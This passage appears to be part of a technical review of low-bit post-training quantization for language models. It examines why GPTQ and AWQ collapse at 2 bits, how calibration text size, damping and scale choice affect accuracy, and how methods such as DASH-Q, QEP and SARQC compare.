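| GPTQ | 0.638 | 0.576 | 0.306 | 6 of 6 |
| AWQ | 0.635 | 0.603 | 0.308 | 6 of 6 |
| OmniQuant | 0.634 | 0.604 | 0.388 | 1 of 6 |
| SignRound V2 | 0.633 | 0.623 | 0.536 | 0 of 6 |
| AQLM | – | – | 0.596 | 0 of 6 |

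The unquantized models average 0.643. GPTQ's 4-bit figure excludes Llama-2-7B, which had an impossible perfect score on one task. All the methods except AQLM, which uses codebooks, quantize in groups of 128 weights.

At 3 bits no model collapses, even with round-to-nearest. The lowest score is 0.417, for Qwen3-1.7B, which scores only 0.559 unquantized. At 2 bits the outcome depends on the method. GPTQ and AWQ clearly beat round-to-nearest at 3 bits but do no better than it at 2 bits. OmniQuant is borderline at 2 bits, where Mistral-7B collapses and three of the other five models score below 0.40. Jiang and colleagues used only OmniQuant's learned clipping, so the full method might do better.

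SignRound V2 stores weights on a uniform 2-bit grid with the same group size as GPTQ and AWQ, and calibrates on the same kind of general text. Its models lose about 11 points of accuracy, but none collapses. The collapse therefore comes from combining a 2-bit grid with a method that can't find good weights on it, not from the coarse grid or the general text alone.

### Better text does not rescue GPTQ and AWQ at 2 bits

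Jiang and colleagues then replaced the general text with a task-informed mixture of general text and training questions from some of the tested task families. They repeated each comparison with four random seeds. At 2 bits, the mixture lowered GPTQ's average accuracy by 0.44 percentage points and raised AWQ's by 0.02. The changes for individual models ranged from −1.93 to +0.77 points with GPTQ and from −0.09 to +0.12 with AWQ. No collapsed model rose back above the cutoff. The mixture did help some methods whose 2-bit models still worked, adding 1.83 points with SignRound V2.

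Other changes had much larger effects. Moving GPTQ from 2 bits to 3 raised average accuracy by 27 points, and switching from GPTQ to SignRound V2 at 2 bits raised it by 23.

Llama-3.1-70B is a partial exception. With general text, GPTQ's 2-bit version scored 0.367, just above the cutoff. The task-informed mixture raised it to 0.390, which closed only about 7 percent of the gap to the unquantized model's 0.722. SignRound V2 reached 0.659 with general text alone.

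A small benefit may not show up in these accuracy results, because a model that is close to guessing can improve internally without answering more questions correctly. The experiment also changed the content of the calibration set far more than its size. It therefore shows that this mixture doesn't prevent the collapse, but not whether GPTQ would have done better with many more tokens.

### How errors build up across layers

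Rounding errors in one layer change the inputs to the next, which then adds errors of its own. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, derives how fast this happens in a simplified network with linear layers only, random weights, and rounding errors that average to zero. Let ν be the squared error that each layer adds, relative to the squared size of its output. After L layers, the relative squared error is

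(1 + ν)^L − 1

Suppose that ν, the relative squared error added by one layer, is 0.002 at 4 bits, a value chosen only for illustration. If ν grows in proportion to the squared rounding error, it is about 0.009 at 3 bits and 0.05 at 2 bits. After 64 layers, the accumulated relative squared error is 0.14 at 4 bits, so most of the signal survives. It rises to 0.80 at 3 bits and 22 at 2 bits, where the error is much larger than the signal. Between 3 and 2 bits, the error added by one layer grows 5.4 times, but the accumulated error grows about 27 times.

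Real Transformers are not linear, and they repeatedly rescale their activations, which limits this growth. The formula therefore can't predict a real model's perplexity, but it shows how a moderate increase in the error per layer can make the whole model fail suddenly.

Several methods are designed to stop the build-up. Like Qronos, Quantization Error Propagation (QEP), by Yamato Arai and Yuma Ichikawa, is designed to match each layer's original output on the original inputs. It shifts the layer's weights before rounding them, and a strength between 0 and 1 sets how much of the shift to apply. In Guo's simplified network, a strength of 1 leaves little more than the last layer's error.

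QEP's results suggest that errors inherited from earlier layers do considerable damage at 3 bits. Guo reports that GPTQ's perplexity on Llama-2-7B fell from 10.88 to 7.90 with QEP's correction at half strength, but only to 8.17 at full strength. The QEP paper attributes the weaker full-strength result to overfitting, since the method calculates the correction from the calibration text.

Guo also counted 60 published comparisons of results with and without QEP, covering four methods, five models and three bit widths. QEP lowered perplexity in 53 of them and raised it in 7. All 7 were at 2 bits, with perplexities above 1,000 whether or not QEP was used. They involved round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ, and included Llama-2-70B, so neither a particular method nor small model size explains them.

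Guo does not identify the cause of these seven failures, but describes two ways such a correction can backfire. First, it can remove an error that was cancelling another. For example, suppose two layers have one weight each, both equal to 1, and the input is 1. If rounding changes the weights to 1.1 and 0.9, the output is 0.99. If QEP first corrects the second weight for the error in the first, and rounding then lowers it by the same 0.1, the output is 0.89. Second, the correction can cause clipping, as GPTQ's corrections also can. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, half-strength correction moved 9 percent of the weights outside the original range of their row.

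Guo looked for the first problem in two small models, on a grid about as fine as a 4-bit one, and found almost no sign of it. With the rounding errors held fixed, the correction reduced every layer's error on the calibration text. But on other text from the same source, it increased the error in 11 of Pythia-160M's 48 linear layers. At 2 bits, a simpler obstacle may be that a layer's inputs have lost most of the original information, which no adjustment to the layer's weights can restore.

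### The choice of scale

Each method also needs a rule for setting the distance between grid values, and at low precision this choice can matter as much as the rounding. von Berg, Datres and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization*, ran GPTQ on several models with 128 sequences from C4 and changed only this rule. They used one scale for each row of weights, instead of one per group, and a symmetric grid with seven values at 3 bits. The results for Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits were:

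| Rule for the scale | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average accuracy, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the largest weight in the row | 41.5 | 47.1% |
| Narrow the grid to reduce rounding and clipping errors | 14.1 | 63.2% |
| The same, counting errors by their cost to GPTQ | 11.8 | 66.3% |
| Formula for normally distributed weights | 930,000 | 40.5% |

The third rule multiplies each squared error by d_j, which also appears in the limit on GPTQ's loss, so errors that later columns can compensate for count less.

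The last rule sets the step size by formula, without a search. For weights that follow a normal distribution, the best 3-bit step is 0.65 times their root-mean-square size, so the grid ends at about 1.95 times that size and clips anything larger. Trained weights don't follow this distribution closely enough, and the model collapses. After von Berg and colleagues applied a rotation that mixes the input channels and spreads out unusually large weights, the same formula gave a perplexity of 9.2. A 3-bit model can thus become usable without any change to the calibration text or rounding procedure.

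From 6 bits upwards, the rules tested gave nearly the same results. Giving each group of 128 weights its own scale made the differences between rules shrink faster as bits increased. At 2 bits, a good rule helps but isn't enough. Even with the rotation, the two search rules tested left Llama-3.1-8B with perplexities of 31 and 39.

The choice of scale still mattered with more calibration text. As the calibration set for Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-125M grew from 16 to 256 sequences, large differences between the rules for choosing it remained at every size, at both 2 and 3 bits. The number of sequences also affected the results, sometimes unevenly.

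The choice of scale may also explain part of GPTQ's collapse at 2 bits. Kim and colleagues' method, DASH-Q, fits the scale and zero point of each group by least squares, counting errors more heavily in channels with large activations. It then rounds the weights again and repeats the fit, nine times in all. With the same 2-bit format, in groups of 32 weights, and the same calibration setup of 128 sequences from WikiText-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 56.5 percent with DASH-Q and 35.7 percent with GPTQ, compared with 67.8 percent unquantized. This format and calibration set are therefore enough to produce a working 2-bit version of the model.

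DASH-Q also differs from GPTQ by ignoring the off-diagonal entries of H and making no corrections between columns. Kim and colleagues attribute most of its advantage to this, arguing that 128 sequences give too noisy an estimate of those entries. Their comparison changes the scale and the correction together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

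## Why too few tokens break GPTQ's error correction

Kim and colleagues attribute GPTQ's poor 2-bit results to noise. In the extreme case, where the calibration set has fewer tokens than the layer has input channels, H contains no information about some of the weight errors that rounding can cause.

### Weight errors that cost nothing on the sample

Each token adds one matrix, x xᵀ, to H, and that matrix covers a single direction in the space of possible inputs. A layer with d input channels has d independent directions, and n tokens can cover at most n of them. The number of independent directions covered is the rank of H. When n is smaller than d, H is singular and so has no inverse, and there are at least d − n independent directions in which an error in a row of weights causes no reconstruction loss.

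If a layer has two inputs and the calibration set has a single token, (1, 1), all four entries of H are 1. If the first weight ends up 1 too high and the second 1 too low, the output for that token changes by 1 − 1 = 0, so the calibration loss is zero. On the input (1, −1), the same errors change the output by 1 + 1 = 2, and the squared error is 4.

GPTQ's correction step tends to produce errors of this kind. If rounding raises the first weight by 0.4, GPTQ without damping lowers the second by 0.4, and the measured loss falls to zero. With one token, any two active channels look perfectly correlated. If the two channels are actually unrelated, and their activations are as large on average in later text as in the sample, the loss on that text is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, twice the loss without the correction.

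The same thing happens in wide layers. As long as at least n columns still have full precision, GPTQ can normally adjust them to restore the layer's original output on all n calibration tokens. The measured loss therefore stays at zero, however large the rounding errors are, and can rise only when fewer than n columns remain.

A token also has to differ from the others to add a direction. In *Task-Circuit Quantization*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025) calibrated GPTQ on short examples such as arithmetic problems and database queries. Padding these to a common length with filler tokens made GPTQ's corrections much less effective, so they changed the code to accept examples of different lengths. They don't explain the effect, but filler tokens give nearly identical inputs, which would increase the token count while adding little to the rank.

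### The threshold in Llama-2-7B

Each block of Llama-2-7B has seven linear layers. Six take 4,096 inputs, and the seventh, called the down-projection, takes 11,008. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the smallest possible number of uncovered directions is:

| Sequences | Tokens | Uncovered, 4,096 inputs | Uncovered, 11,008 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 8,960 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 0 | 6,912 |
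| 4 | 8,192 | 0 | 2,816 |
| 6 | 12,288 | 0 | 0 |

With four sequences, GPTQ can round the first 2,816 columns of every down-projection with no measured loss beyond the small amount that damping adds.

Kim and colleagues quantized this model with calibration sets of different sizes. GPTQ's perplexity was above 100 with four sequences or fewer and stabilized as they added more. DASH-Q's stayed between 8.22 and 8.36 at every size, including two sequences. Kim and colleagues don't give the bit width, but it was probably 2 bits, because a 3-bit DASH-Q model should have a perplexity well below 8. The unquantized model's perplexity is 5.47, and Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on weight drift, measured 6.80 for GPTQ at 3 bits with groups of 128.

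GPTQ therefore fails at calibration sizes for which H cannot have full rank in the widest layer. Linking the failure to rank is an inference, because Kim and colleagues report only "severe numerical instability" and don't mention rank. At four sequences, the uncovered directions are all in the down-projections. Every block has a down-projection, but together they hold only 22 percent of the blocks' weights. More text also makes every entry of H more accurate, so varying the amount of calibration text can't separate the effect of missing directions from that of sampling noise. Calibrating only the down-projections on a few sequences and all the other layers on many would separate them better.

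### Sampling noise above full rank

Six sequences could give H full rank in every layer, but full rank would not make the corrections reliable. GPTQ's least-squares fit in effect predicts the activation in the column being rounded from the activations in the columns not yet rounded. Like any regression with many predictors and little data, it fits chance patterns.

Suppose that all the channels are uncorrelated and equally large. In a sample of n independent tokens, the measured correlation between two channels will typically be off by about 1/√n. GPTQ treats this as a real correlation and shifts the later channel's weight by about 1/√n of the rounding error in the earlier one. On new text, each shift increases the loss from that rounding error by about 1/n, compared with no correction. With eight sequences, or 16,384 tokens, that is only 0.006 percent. But the first column of a down-projection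 has 11,007 columns after it, and shifting all of them adds 67 percent.

The real penalty is larger, because the regression estimates all the shifts together. For independent, normally distributed inputs there is a standard formula. With p later columns, the part of the error that GPTQ can't remove looks smaller on the calibration text than it really is, by a factor of (n − p)/n, and on new text it is larger by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − p − 1). The correction helps only if the later channels really account for more than p/(n − 1) of the column's average squared activation. For the first column of a down-projection, without damping, this gives:

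| Sequences | Remaining error on calibration text | Remaining error on new text | Share the later channels must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 9.6 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 16 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 128 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 4% |

An error of 1 would remain if GPTQ used the true correlations. With six sequences, the error is 0.1 on the calibration data but almost 10 on new text. Later columns have fewer predictors, so their error on new text increases less.

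The usual 128 sequences provide fewer effective samples than the 262,144 tokens they contain, because neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent and real activations have far more extreme values than a normal distribution. The formula can't be used to calculate how many fewer, so its estimate that 128 sequences should be plenty may be too optimistic.

Kim and colleagues computed H in the tenth block of Llama-2-7B from sets of 8 to 2,048 sequences and summed the absolute differences between its entries and those of an H computed from 4,096 sequences. The diagonal entries were close even with small sets, while the off-diagonal entries still differed noticeably with much larger ones. They then drew 100 pairs of independent sets of 128 sequences, computed H from each set, and multiplied the off-diagonal entries by a factor between 0 and 1. At 0, which leaves only the diagonal, the two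 versions of H in a pair agreed closely. Even a small positive factor brought the relative difference close to its value at a factor of 1, because a layer with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 diagonal entries and 16.8 million off-diagonal ones.

They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for individual entries by dividing the absolute value of an entry's average over many calibration sets by its standard deviation between sets. At a ratio of 1, the entry's values from two sets typically differ by 1.4 times the size of that average. The ratio was high for the diagonal entries and low for most of the off-diagonal ones.

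These measurements show that most off-diagonal entries are unstable, but not that using them does harm. If two channels are unrelated, the true entry is zero and its signal-to-noise ratio is close to zero however much text is used. Most of the low ratios could come from such pairs. With independent, normally distributed activations and 262,144 tokens, the ratio would be about 360 for a diagonal entry, 5 for a pair of channels with a correlation of 0.01, and 0.5 for a pair with a correlation of 0.001. GPTQ might still gain more from the larger correlations than it loses from the small ones. Comparing entries of H doesn't measure their combined effect on the shifts, which depend on the inverse of H.

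The upper end of the size sweep is also hard to interpret. Above 256 sequences, GPTQ's perplexity fluctuated or rose slightly, and Kim and colleagues suggest that H was still unreliable. But sampling noise shrinks as the sample grows, so noise alone would make the curve flatten, not rise.

Repeating the quantization with different random samples measures the effect of sampling more directly. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *CMPQ* at 2 bits for GPTAQ, a variant of GPTQ that also corrects for errors inherited from earlier layers. Over four draws of 128 sequences from C4, the WikiText-2 perplexity of Qwen3-8B averaged 27.5 with a standard deviation of 4.3, and its accuracy on six tasks averaged 52.6 percent with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. For Qwen3-14B, perplexity varied by only 0.45 around 14.8. At the usual sample size, the choice of random sample can therefore affect the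 quality of a 2-bit model, but in these tests it did not determine whether the model worked.

### Damping and its cost

Damping is the usual remedy for a singular H. Zhang and Saab (2026) point out in *GPTQ-intrinsic LoRA* that damping in effect adds artificial inputs to the sample, and that these are enough to give H full rank. GPTQ can therefore run on a single token.

Damping makes H invertible but adds no information about the directions the sample doesn't cover. In the example with the token (1, 1), the usual damping is λ = 0.01. The weight error (1, −1) now has a penalty of 0.01 × (1 + 1) = 0.02 instead of zero, but it would produce a squared output error of 4 on the input (1, −1). After raising the first weight by 0.4, GPTQ lowers the second by 0.396 instead of 0.4. Damping at this level mainly makes GPTQ choose the smallest of the many weight changes that fit the sample.

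Damping is sometimes too weak to make the calculation work. Xiao and colleagues report that the official GPTQ code sometimes fails at low bit widths because the Cholesky factorization breaks down. This factorization takes square roots of numbers that would all be positive in exact arithmetic. With 1 percent damping, GPTQ multiplies the squared error in an uncovered direction by 0.01 times the average diagonal entry, and in the most heavily penalized direction by up to d times the average, where d is the number of inputs. For 11,008 inputs, the ratio between these factors can reach 1.1 million. Because 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits, accumulated rounding errors can turn a small positive number into a negative one.

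Xiao and colleagues don't say why the factorization fails at low bit widths in particular. One possible reason is that GPTQ computes H from the outputs of blocks it has already quantized, and at 2 bits these outputs can be badly distorted. Xiao and colleagues increase λ step by step until the factorization succeeds. This keeps the program running, but the strength of the corrections then depends on how large λ must be for the factorization to succeed. Even if a layer's factorization succeeds at the first attempt, its corrections can still fit noise.

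Zhang and Saab's method adds columns to the calibration data that are combinations of existing ones, so its H is always singular, however much text there is. They avoid the numerical problem by replacing the Cholesky factorization with a more stable procedure, which also lets them use a smaller λ. This procedure still can't supply directions that are missing from the text.

Stronger damping also weakens the corrections for real correlations. Pan and colleagues measured the cost on Qwen3-8B at 2 bits, with 128 sequences from C4 and groups of 128 weights:

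| λ, relative to the average diagonal entry | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | Average accuracy, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.4 | 22.9 | 59.0% |
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 27.7 | 51.0% |
| 1 | 49.5 | 45.1 | 49.5% |

The unquantized model has perplexities of 7.0 and 10.4 and an accuracy of 74.9 percent. The increase in perplexity from 24.4 to 31.6 is much larger than the variation from drawing different calibration sequences, which had a standard deviation of 0.9 for the paper's own method. Perplexity also rose on WikiText-2, which was not the source of the calibration text. In this setup, the corrections that stronger damping suppressed must have helped on balance. This is evidence against always ignoring the off-diagonal entries when there are only 128 sequences.

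Damping can vary by direction. CMPQ, Pan and colleagues' method, adds it mainly in directions where a layer's inputs in the partly quantized model differ from those in the original model. With the same total damping, WikiText-2 perplexity was 23.0, 23.7 and 27.1 at the three strengths, so strong damping did much less harm than when it was uniform. But CMPQ estimates these differences from the same calibration tokens. With n tokens, the inputs and the differences together cover at most 2n directions, which still leaves some uncovered when the set is very small.

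### Using only the diagonal

Multiplying the off-diagonal entries of H by a factor below 1 has the same effect on GPTQ's shifts as damping each channel in proportion to its own diagonal entry. A factor of 0.99 corresponds to damping of about 1 percent, and a factor of 0.5 to damping of 100 percent. DASH-Q takes this to the limit and sets the factor to zero. Its loss for a row of weights is

h₁(w₁ − ŵ₁)² + h₂(w₂ − ŵ₂)² + …

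where h_j is the diagonal entry for channel j. No term involves two channels, so what remains is to choose a good grid for each group. DASH-Q starts from the full range of the group, and each of its repeated least-squares fits draws a straight line from the current integer codes to the original weights, counting each weight in proportion to h_j. The slope of the line is the new scale, and its intercept gives the new zero point.

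In a group of four weights, for example 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0, suppose the two middle channels have an h of 10 and the outer two an h of 1. The full-range 2-bit grid is 0, 1, 2, 3, and the weights get the codes 0, 0, 1 and 3. The weight 0.4 is off by 0.4 in an important channel, and the total loss is 1.70. The fitted line has a slope of 0.755 and an intercept of 0.281, which gives the grid 0.28, 1.04, 1.79, 2.55. The errors in the outer weights grow to 0.28 and 0.45, but the errors in the two important channels are now 0.12 and 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.61. Rounding again gives the same codes, so the procedure has converged.

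The calibration text affects DASH-Q only through the values h_j. Each h_j is an average of squares, so its relative error shrinks quickly as tokens are added. The method never inverts H, so a singular H causes no difficulty. This explains why DASH-Q's perplexity changed by no more than 0.14 in the size sweep. Its perplexity was also lower than GPTQ's at every size.

Discarding the off-diagonal entries loses cancellations like the one in the two-weight example, and at higher bit widths this loss shows up in perplexity. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 128 sequences, DASH-Q had perplexities of 7.55 at 4 bits and 8.52 at 3 bits, compared with 7.48 and 8.33 for GPTQ, although DASH-Q had the higher average accuracy at both widths. QuIP and QuaRot, which rotate the input channels before applying GPTQ-type corrections, had 3-bit perplexities of 8.24 and 8.19 and accuracies within 0.6 points of DASH-Q's.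 The off-diagonal entries from 128 sequences therefore contain some usable information, at least for text like the calibration text.

At 2 bits, DASH-Q had lower perplexity than all three, but some of that advantage may come from how it fits the grid. Running GPTQ's corrections on DASH-Q's grid would show whether the correlations themselves raise perplexity.

### Penalizing drift from the original weights

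A third approach keeps all of H and adds Zhao and colleagues' penalty on weight drift. In a direction the calibration data doesn't cover, the reconstruction loss is zero, so only the penalty limits the error. The uniform version of the penalty is stronger damping. The full method, SARQC, penalizes errors more heavily in channels with large activations or small weights, so it holds those weights closer to their original values. It also sets the penalty strength, λ, by testing which value works best on held-out calibration text.

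They justify the penalty with a bound on how far the loss on the sample can be from the true loss. Let R be the largest allowed distance between the quantized and original weights (the square root of the sum of squared errors), M the largest possible length of an input, K the number of quantized versions within that distance, and n the number of tokens. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these versions satisfies

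|true loss − calibration loss| ≤ R² M² · √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n )

The proof uses the fact that the squared output error on a single token lies between 0 and R²M². Hoeffding's inequality therefore limits how far the average squared error over n independent tokens is likely to be from its expected value. Because the method picks one of K versions after seeing the data, this limit has to hold for all K at once, which introduces a log K term into the limit.

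The bound falls as the sample grows and rises with the square of the drift, which is the argument for the penalty. But its value is far too large to be useful, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may be loose because K is so large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has 4 to the power of 16.8 million possible 2-bit versions on a fixed grid. Even if each weight could go only to one of its two nearest grid values, the square root in the bound would be about 4.7 for 262,144 tokens. The two losses can never differ by more than R²M², so a bound of 4.7 times that amount adds no information.

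The loss is a sum over rows, so the argument can be applied to each row separately, which lowers the factor to about 0.1 even with all four grid values allowed. But an error unrelated to the inputs has a loss of at most about R²M²/4,096, so the uncertainty would still be hundreds of times larger than the loss itself. The bound also assumes that the tokens are independent and come from the same source as the later text.

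The first step of the proof applies more widely than the final result. For any input, the squared output error is at most R² times the squared length of the input. Less drift therefore lowers this bound for all text, including text unlike the calibration sample. Minimizing drift alone doesn't give the best rounding, since round-to-nearest has the smallest drift on a given grid and still collapses at 2 bits. The strength of the drift penalty therefore has to be set by experiment.

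For Llama-2-7B, with 128 sequences from WikiText-2 and groups of 128 weights, Zhao and colleagues found:

| Method | Perplexity, 3 bits | Accuracy on seven tests, 3 bits | Perplexity, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 5.47 | 63.5% | 5.47 |
| GPTQ | 6.80 | 56.2% | 1,890 |
| Uniform penalty | 7.49 | 58.4% | 397 |
| Larger penalty on important channels | 6.63 | 58.7% | 225 |

At 3 bits, the uniform penalty worsened perplexity on WikiText-2 but improved accuracy on the other tests, as one would expect if GPTQ had fitted its corrections too closely to Wikipedia. At 2 bits, the penalty reduced perplexity by a factor of five to eight, but the model remained unusable. The improvement was greater for Mixtral-8x7B, whose subnetworks each process only part of the calibration text. Its perplexity fell from 1,079 to 34 with the uniform penalty and to 31 with the full one.

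These results seem to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that damping of 0.1 was already harmful at 2 bits. Averaged over the channels, the penalties that Zhao and colleagues tried for the full method were 0.25 to 0.75 times the average diagonal entry. But their 2-bit GPTQ models had already collapsed, whereas Pan and colleagues also searched for the best clipping range and reordered the columns, and their model still worked. Shrinking GPTQ's corrections helps when they push many weights outside the range of a badly chosen grid, but on a better grid the same corrections can be worth keeping. A single value of λ is therefore unlikely to suit every setup.

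The best value of λ is hard to determine even within one setup. When Zhao and colleagues varied the full penalty on Llama-2-7B at 4 bits, average accuracy on eight tests rose from 54.0 percent without any penalty or damping to 56.9 percent at λ = 0.3, then fell to 55.2 percent at λ = 1. Accuracy at λ = 0.5 was 0.7 points lower than at 0.3, but more than half of that difference came from six of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

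If the penalty compensates for missing information, it should help most when there is little calibration text. Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of calibration samples, at both 2 and 3 bits. GPTQ lost considerable accuracy with small sets, where the penalized version had its largest advantage.

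## How much calibration text different methods and architectures need

GPTQ needs a lot of text because it must estimate how pairs of input channels vary together. AWQ and many newer methods estimate less from the text, and their developers often report that a few dozen sequences are enough. Other methods keep improving until the calibration set holds millions of tokens. Some model architectures also need more text because each set of weights processes only a small share of the tokens.

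### AWQ's tenfold claim

Lin and colleagues claimed in 2023 that AWQ needs about a tenth of GPTQ's calibration text. When they quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits in groups of 128 weights, AWQ reached a lower perplexity with 16 sequences than GPTQ did with 192, a twelvefold difference that they describe as tenfold. They attribute AWQ's smaller requirement to its reliance on simple channel averages.

Sampling theory supports this explanation. If each sequence has 2,048 tokens, 16 sequences hold 32,768. If the activations were independent and normally distributed, the measured average for a channel would typically be off by 0.76/√n, where n is the number of tokens, or 0.4 percent. Even if neighbouring tokens were so alike that a whole sequence was worth only ten independent ones, the error would be about 6 percent. GPTQ needs more text because it has to estimate the correlations between inputs. The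 widest layers of OPT-6.7B have 16,384 inputs, so 32,768 tokens amount to only two per input. By the regression formula for independent inputs, the error that GPTQ leaves in the first column of such a layer would be twice as large on new text as with the true correlations. With 192 sequences, it would be only 4 percent larger.

However, the comparison shows only when AWQ overtakes GPTQ, not how quickly each method approaches its own best result. AWQ was often the better method at 3 bits. On Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.24 for AWQ and 6.43 for GPTQ. A method that reaches a lower perplexity can overtake the other on very little text, even if both gain equally from more. The factor of 12 also comes from a single model at 3 bits, so it isn't evidence about 2 bits, where AWQ usually collapses.

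In *Enhancing Post-Training Quantization via Future Activation Awareness*, Lv, Fan and colleagues (2026) used AWQ to quantize Qwen2.5-7B to 3 bits with 16, 32, 64 and 128 calibration samples. Perplexity on WikiText-2 varied by 0.21 without any trend, and it was slightly lower with 16 samples than with 128. The unquantized model had a perplexity of 6.85, and round-to-nearest quantization raised it to 12.11. Sixteen samples were enough for AWQ to remove about three quarters of that increase.

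Perplexity on C4 and WikiText-2 rose and fell together, so the variation reflects real differences between the quantized models. But each size was run only once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the variation came from the number of samples and how much from which samples happened to be drawn.

Lv and colleagues ran this sweep to support their own method, FAQ, which computes AWQ's scaling factors partly from the activations of later layers. Across the four sizes, FAQ's perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.030, compared with 0.088 for AWQ, which they take as evidence that FAQ is less sensitive to biased calibration data. With four runs per method, the difference in variance falls just short of the usual 5 percent threshold in a one-sided test. Smaller random samples are also noisier, but not necessarily more biased. Their result is stronger evidence about AWQ, because they had an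 interest in showing that AWQ was unstable and still found that 16 samples worked as well as 128.

### Sweeps for newer methods

Four other recent methods come with their own tests of calibration size.

- **LoopQuant**, from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopQuant*, compresses looped language models, which run each token through the same layers several times.
- **AF1**, from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *All for 1-Bit*, replaces each weight matrix with the product of two matrices that contain only +1 and −1, together with some scales. It needs an average of 1 bit per original weight.
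- **GLVQ**, from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression*, learns a separate lattice for each group of weights and rounds the weights to points on it.
- **FidelityQ**, from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FidelityQ*, gives each row of weights its own four grid values, then trains those values to bring the model's predictions closer to the original ones.

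The table shows how perplexity on WikiText-2 changed with the size of the calibration set.

| Method | Model | Bits | Sizes tried | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ and GPTQ | OPT-6.7B | 3 | 16 sequences (AWQ), 192 (GPTQ) | Lower for AWQ |
| AWQ | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 16, 32, 64, 128 samples | 8.09, 8.21, 8.01, 8.16 |
| FAQ | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 16, 32, 64, 128 samples | 8.09, 8.03, 8.03, 8.05 |
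| LoopQuant | Looped model | 4 | 32 to 512 samples | Varies by less than 0.05 |
| AF1 | Not named | 1 | 32 to 512 samples | Narrow range, lowest near 256 |
| GLVQ | Llama-2-7B | 2 | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 million tokens | 5.97, 5.84, 5.78, 5.74, 5.69, 5.71 |
| FidelityQ | Qwen3-8B | 2 | 512, 1,024 sequences of C4 | 17.18, 16.44 |

These sizes are hard to compare because samples differ in length, and Lv and colleagues don't give the length of theirs. Sixteen samples hold 32,768 tokens at 2,048 tokens each, but only 8,192 at 512 each. With 2,048-token samples, GLVQ's smallest set would be 49 samples and its best about 1,950, while 512 samples would hold about a million tokens. GLVQ's perplexity fell by another 0.09 between one million and four million tokens, so a sweep that ends at 512 samples could miss a similar late improvement.

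Increasing GLVQ's calibration set from 100,000 to 4 million tokens cut the perplexity added by quantization by about a third. The unquantized model's perplexity was 5.12. The gain is useful, but the quantized model already worked well with the smallest set.

### Why some methods benefit from more text

AF1 is nearly insensitive to calibration size at 1 bit, while GLVQ and FidelityQ improve with more text at 2 bits, so bit width alone doesn't explain the differences. The way AF1 uses the text is a better explanation. Like AWQ, it starts with averages for individual channels, in this case the mean squared activation of each input and the mean squared gradient of each output. It then fixes the +1 and −1 entries and trains only the scales. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 10,000 scales at an even 1-bit budget.

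The number of settings a method trains doesn't predict how much calibration text it needs either. In a layer of that size, GLVQ with eight-dimensional lattices trains only 65 settings for each group of 128 columns, or 2,080 in total. That is about a fifth as many as AF1 trains, yet GLVQ kept improving with more text up to 4 million tokens.

One reason may be that GLVQ's sweep changes the relative strength of a penalty as well as the amount of text. To prevent overfitting, the method penalizes moving each lattice away from its starting point. The published formula sums the reconstruction error over all the calibration tokens but fixes the penalty's weight at 0.1. If the code follows the formula, using 40 times as many tokens makes the penalty 40 times weaker relative to the error. Some of the improvement could then come from giving the lattices more freedom, which is also possible with a small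 calibration set if the penalty's weight is lowered.

FidelityQ's gain from doubling the calibration text may also come partly from additional training. Chen and colleagues list settings of three passes through the calibration set with one update per sequence, so going from 512 to 1,024 sequences doubles the number of updates from 1,536 to 3,072. Six passes through the smaller set would show how much of the gain came from the additional updates.

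The choice of sequences also had a sizeable effect on WikiText-2 perplexity. With 512 sequences, taking them from FineWeb, another large collection of web pages, instead of C4 lowered it from 17.18 to 16.75, more than half the gain from doubling the C4 set. In a separate comparison, also with 512 sequences, choosing those on which the quantized and original models disagreed most gave 16.69, compared with 17.05 for a random choice. On C4, however, each change lowered perplexity by only about 0.1, while doubling the set lowered it by 1.09. Better selection therefore didn't replace the benefit of more text, or of the longer training that came with it.

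Almost all of these sweeps come from the developers of the method being tested, who have an interest in showing that it needs little data. The two most reassuring results, for LoopQuant and AF1, come from overlapping teams. A method's accuracy can also be poor even if it stays stable across calibration set sizes. With its default calibration set of 128 sequences, AF1 raises Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 6.14 to 22.18, and a larger set may be unable to fix errors caused by using so few bits.

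### When more text gives a worse result

In several sweeps, the largest calibration set did not give the lowest perplexity. AF1's perplexity rose slightly when the set grew beyond 256 samples, and GLVQ's rose slightly when it grew beyond 4 million tokens. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPTQ's perplexity fluctuated or rose beyond 256 sequences. Overfitting to the larger set probably doesn't explain these results, because chance patterns in a sample normally become weaker as it grows. By the regression formula, for the first column of a layer with 11,008 inputs, GPTQ's error on new text is 2.1 percent higher with 256 sequences than with the true correlations, and only 1.1 percent higher with 512.

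More data can make a regression worse in one range. With very little damping, the error on new text can rise as the sample grows, peaking where the number of tokens equals the number of inputs. For the widest layers of Llama-2-7B, the peak would be at about 5.4 sequences. Dependence between neighbouring tokens could move the peak to a larger sample, but it would reach 256 sequences only if 48 tokens carried only as much information as one independent token.

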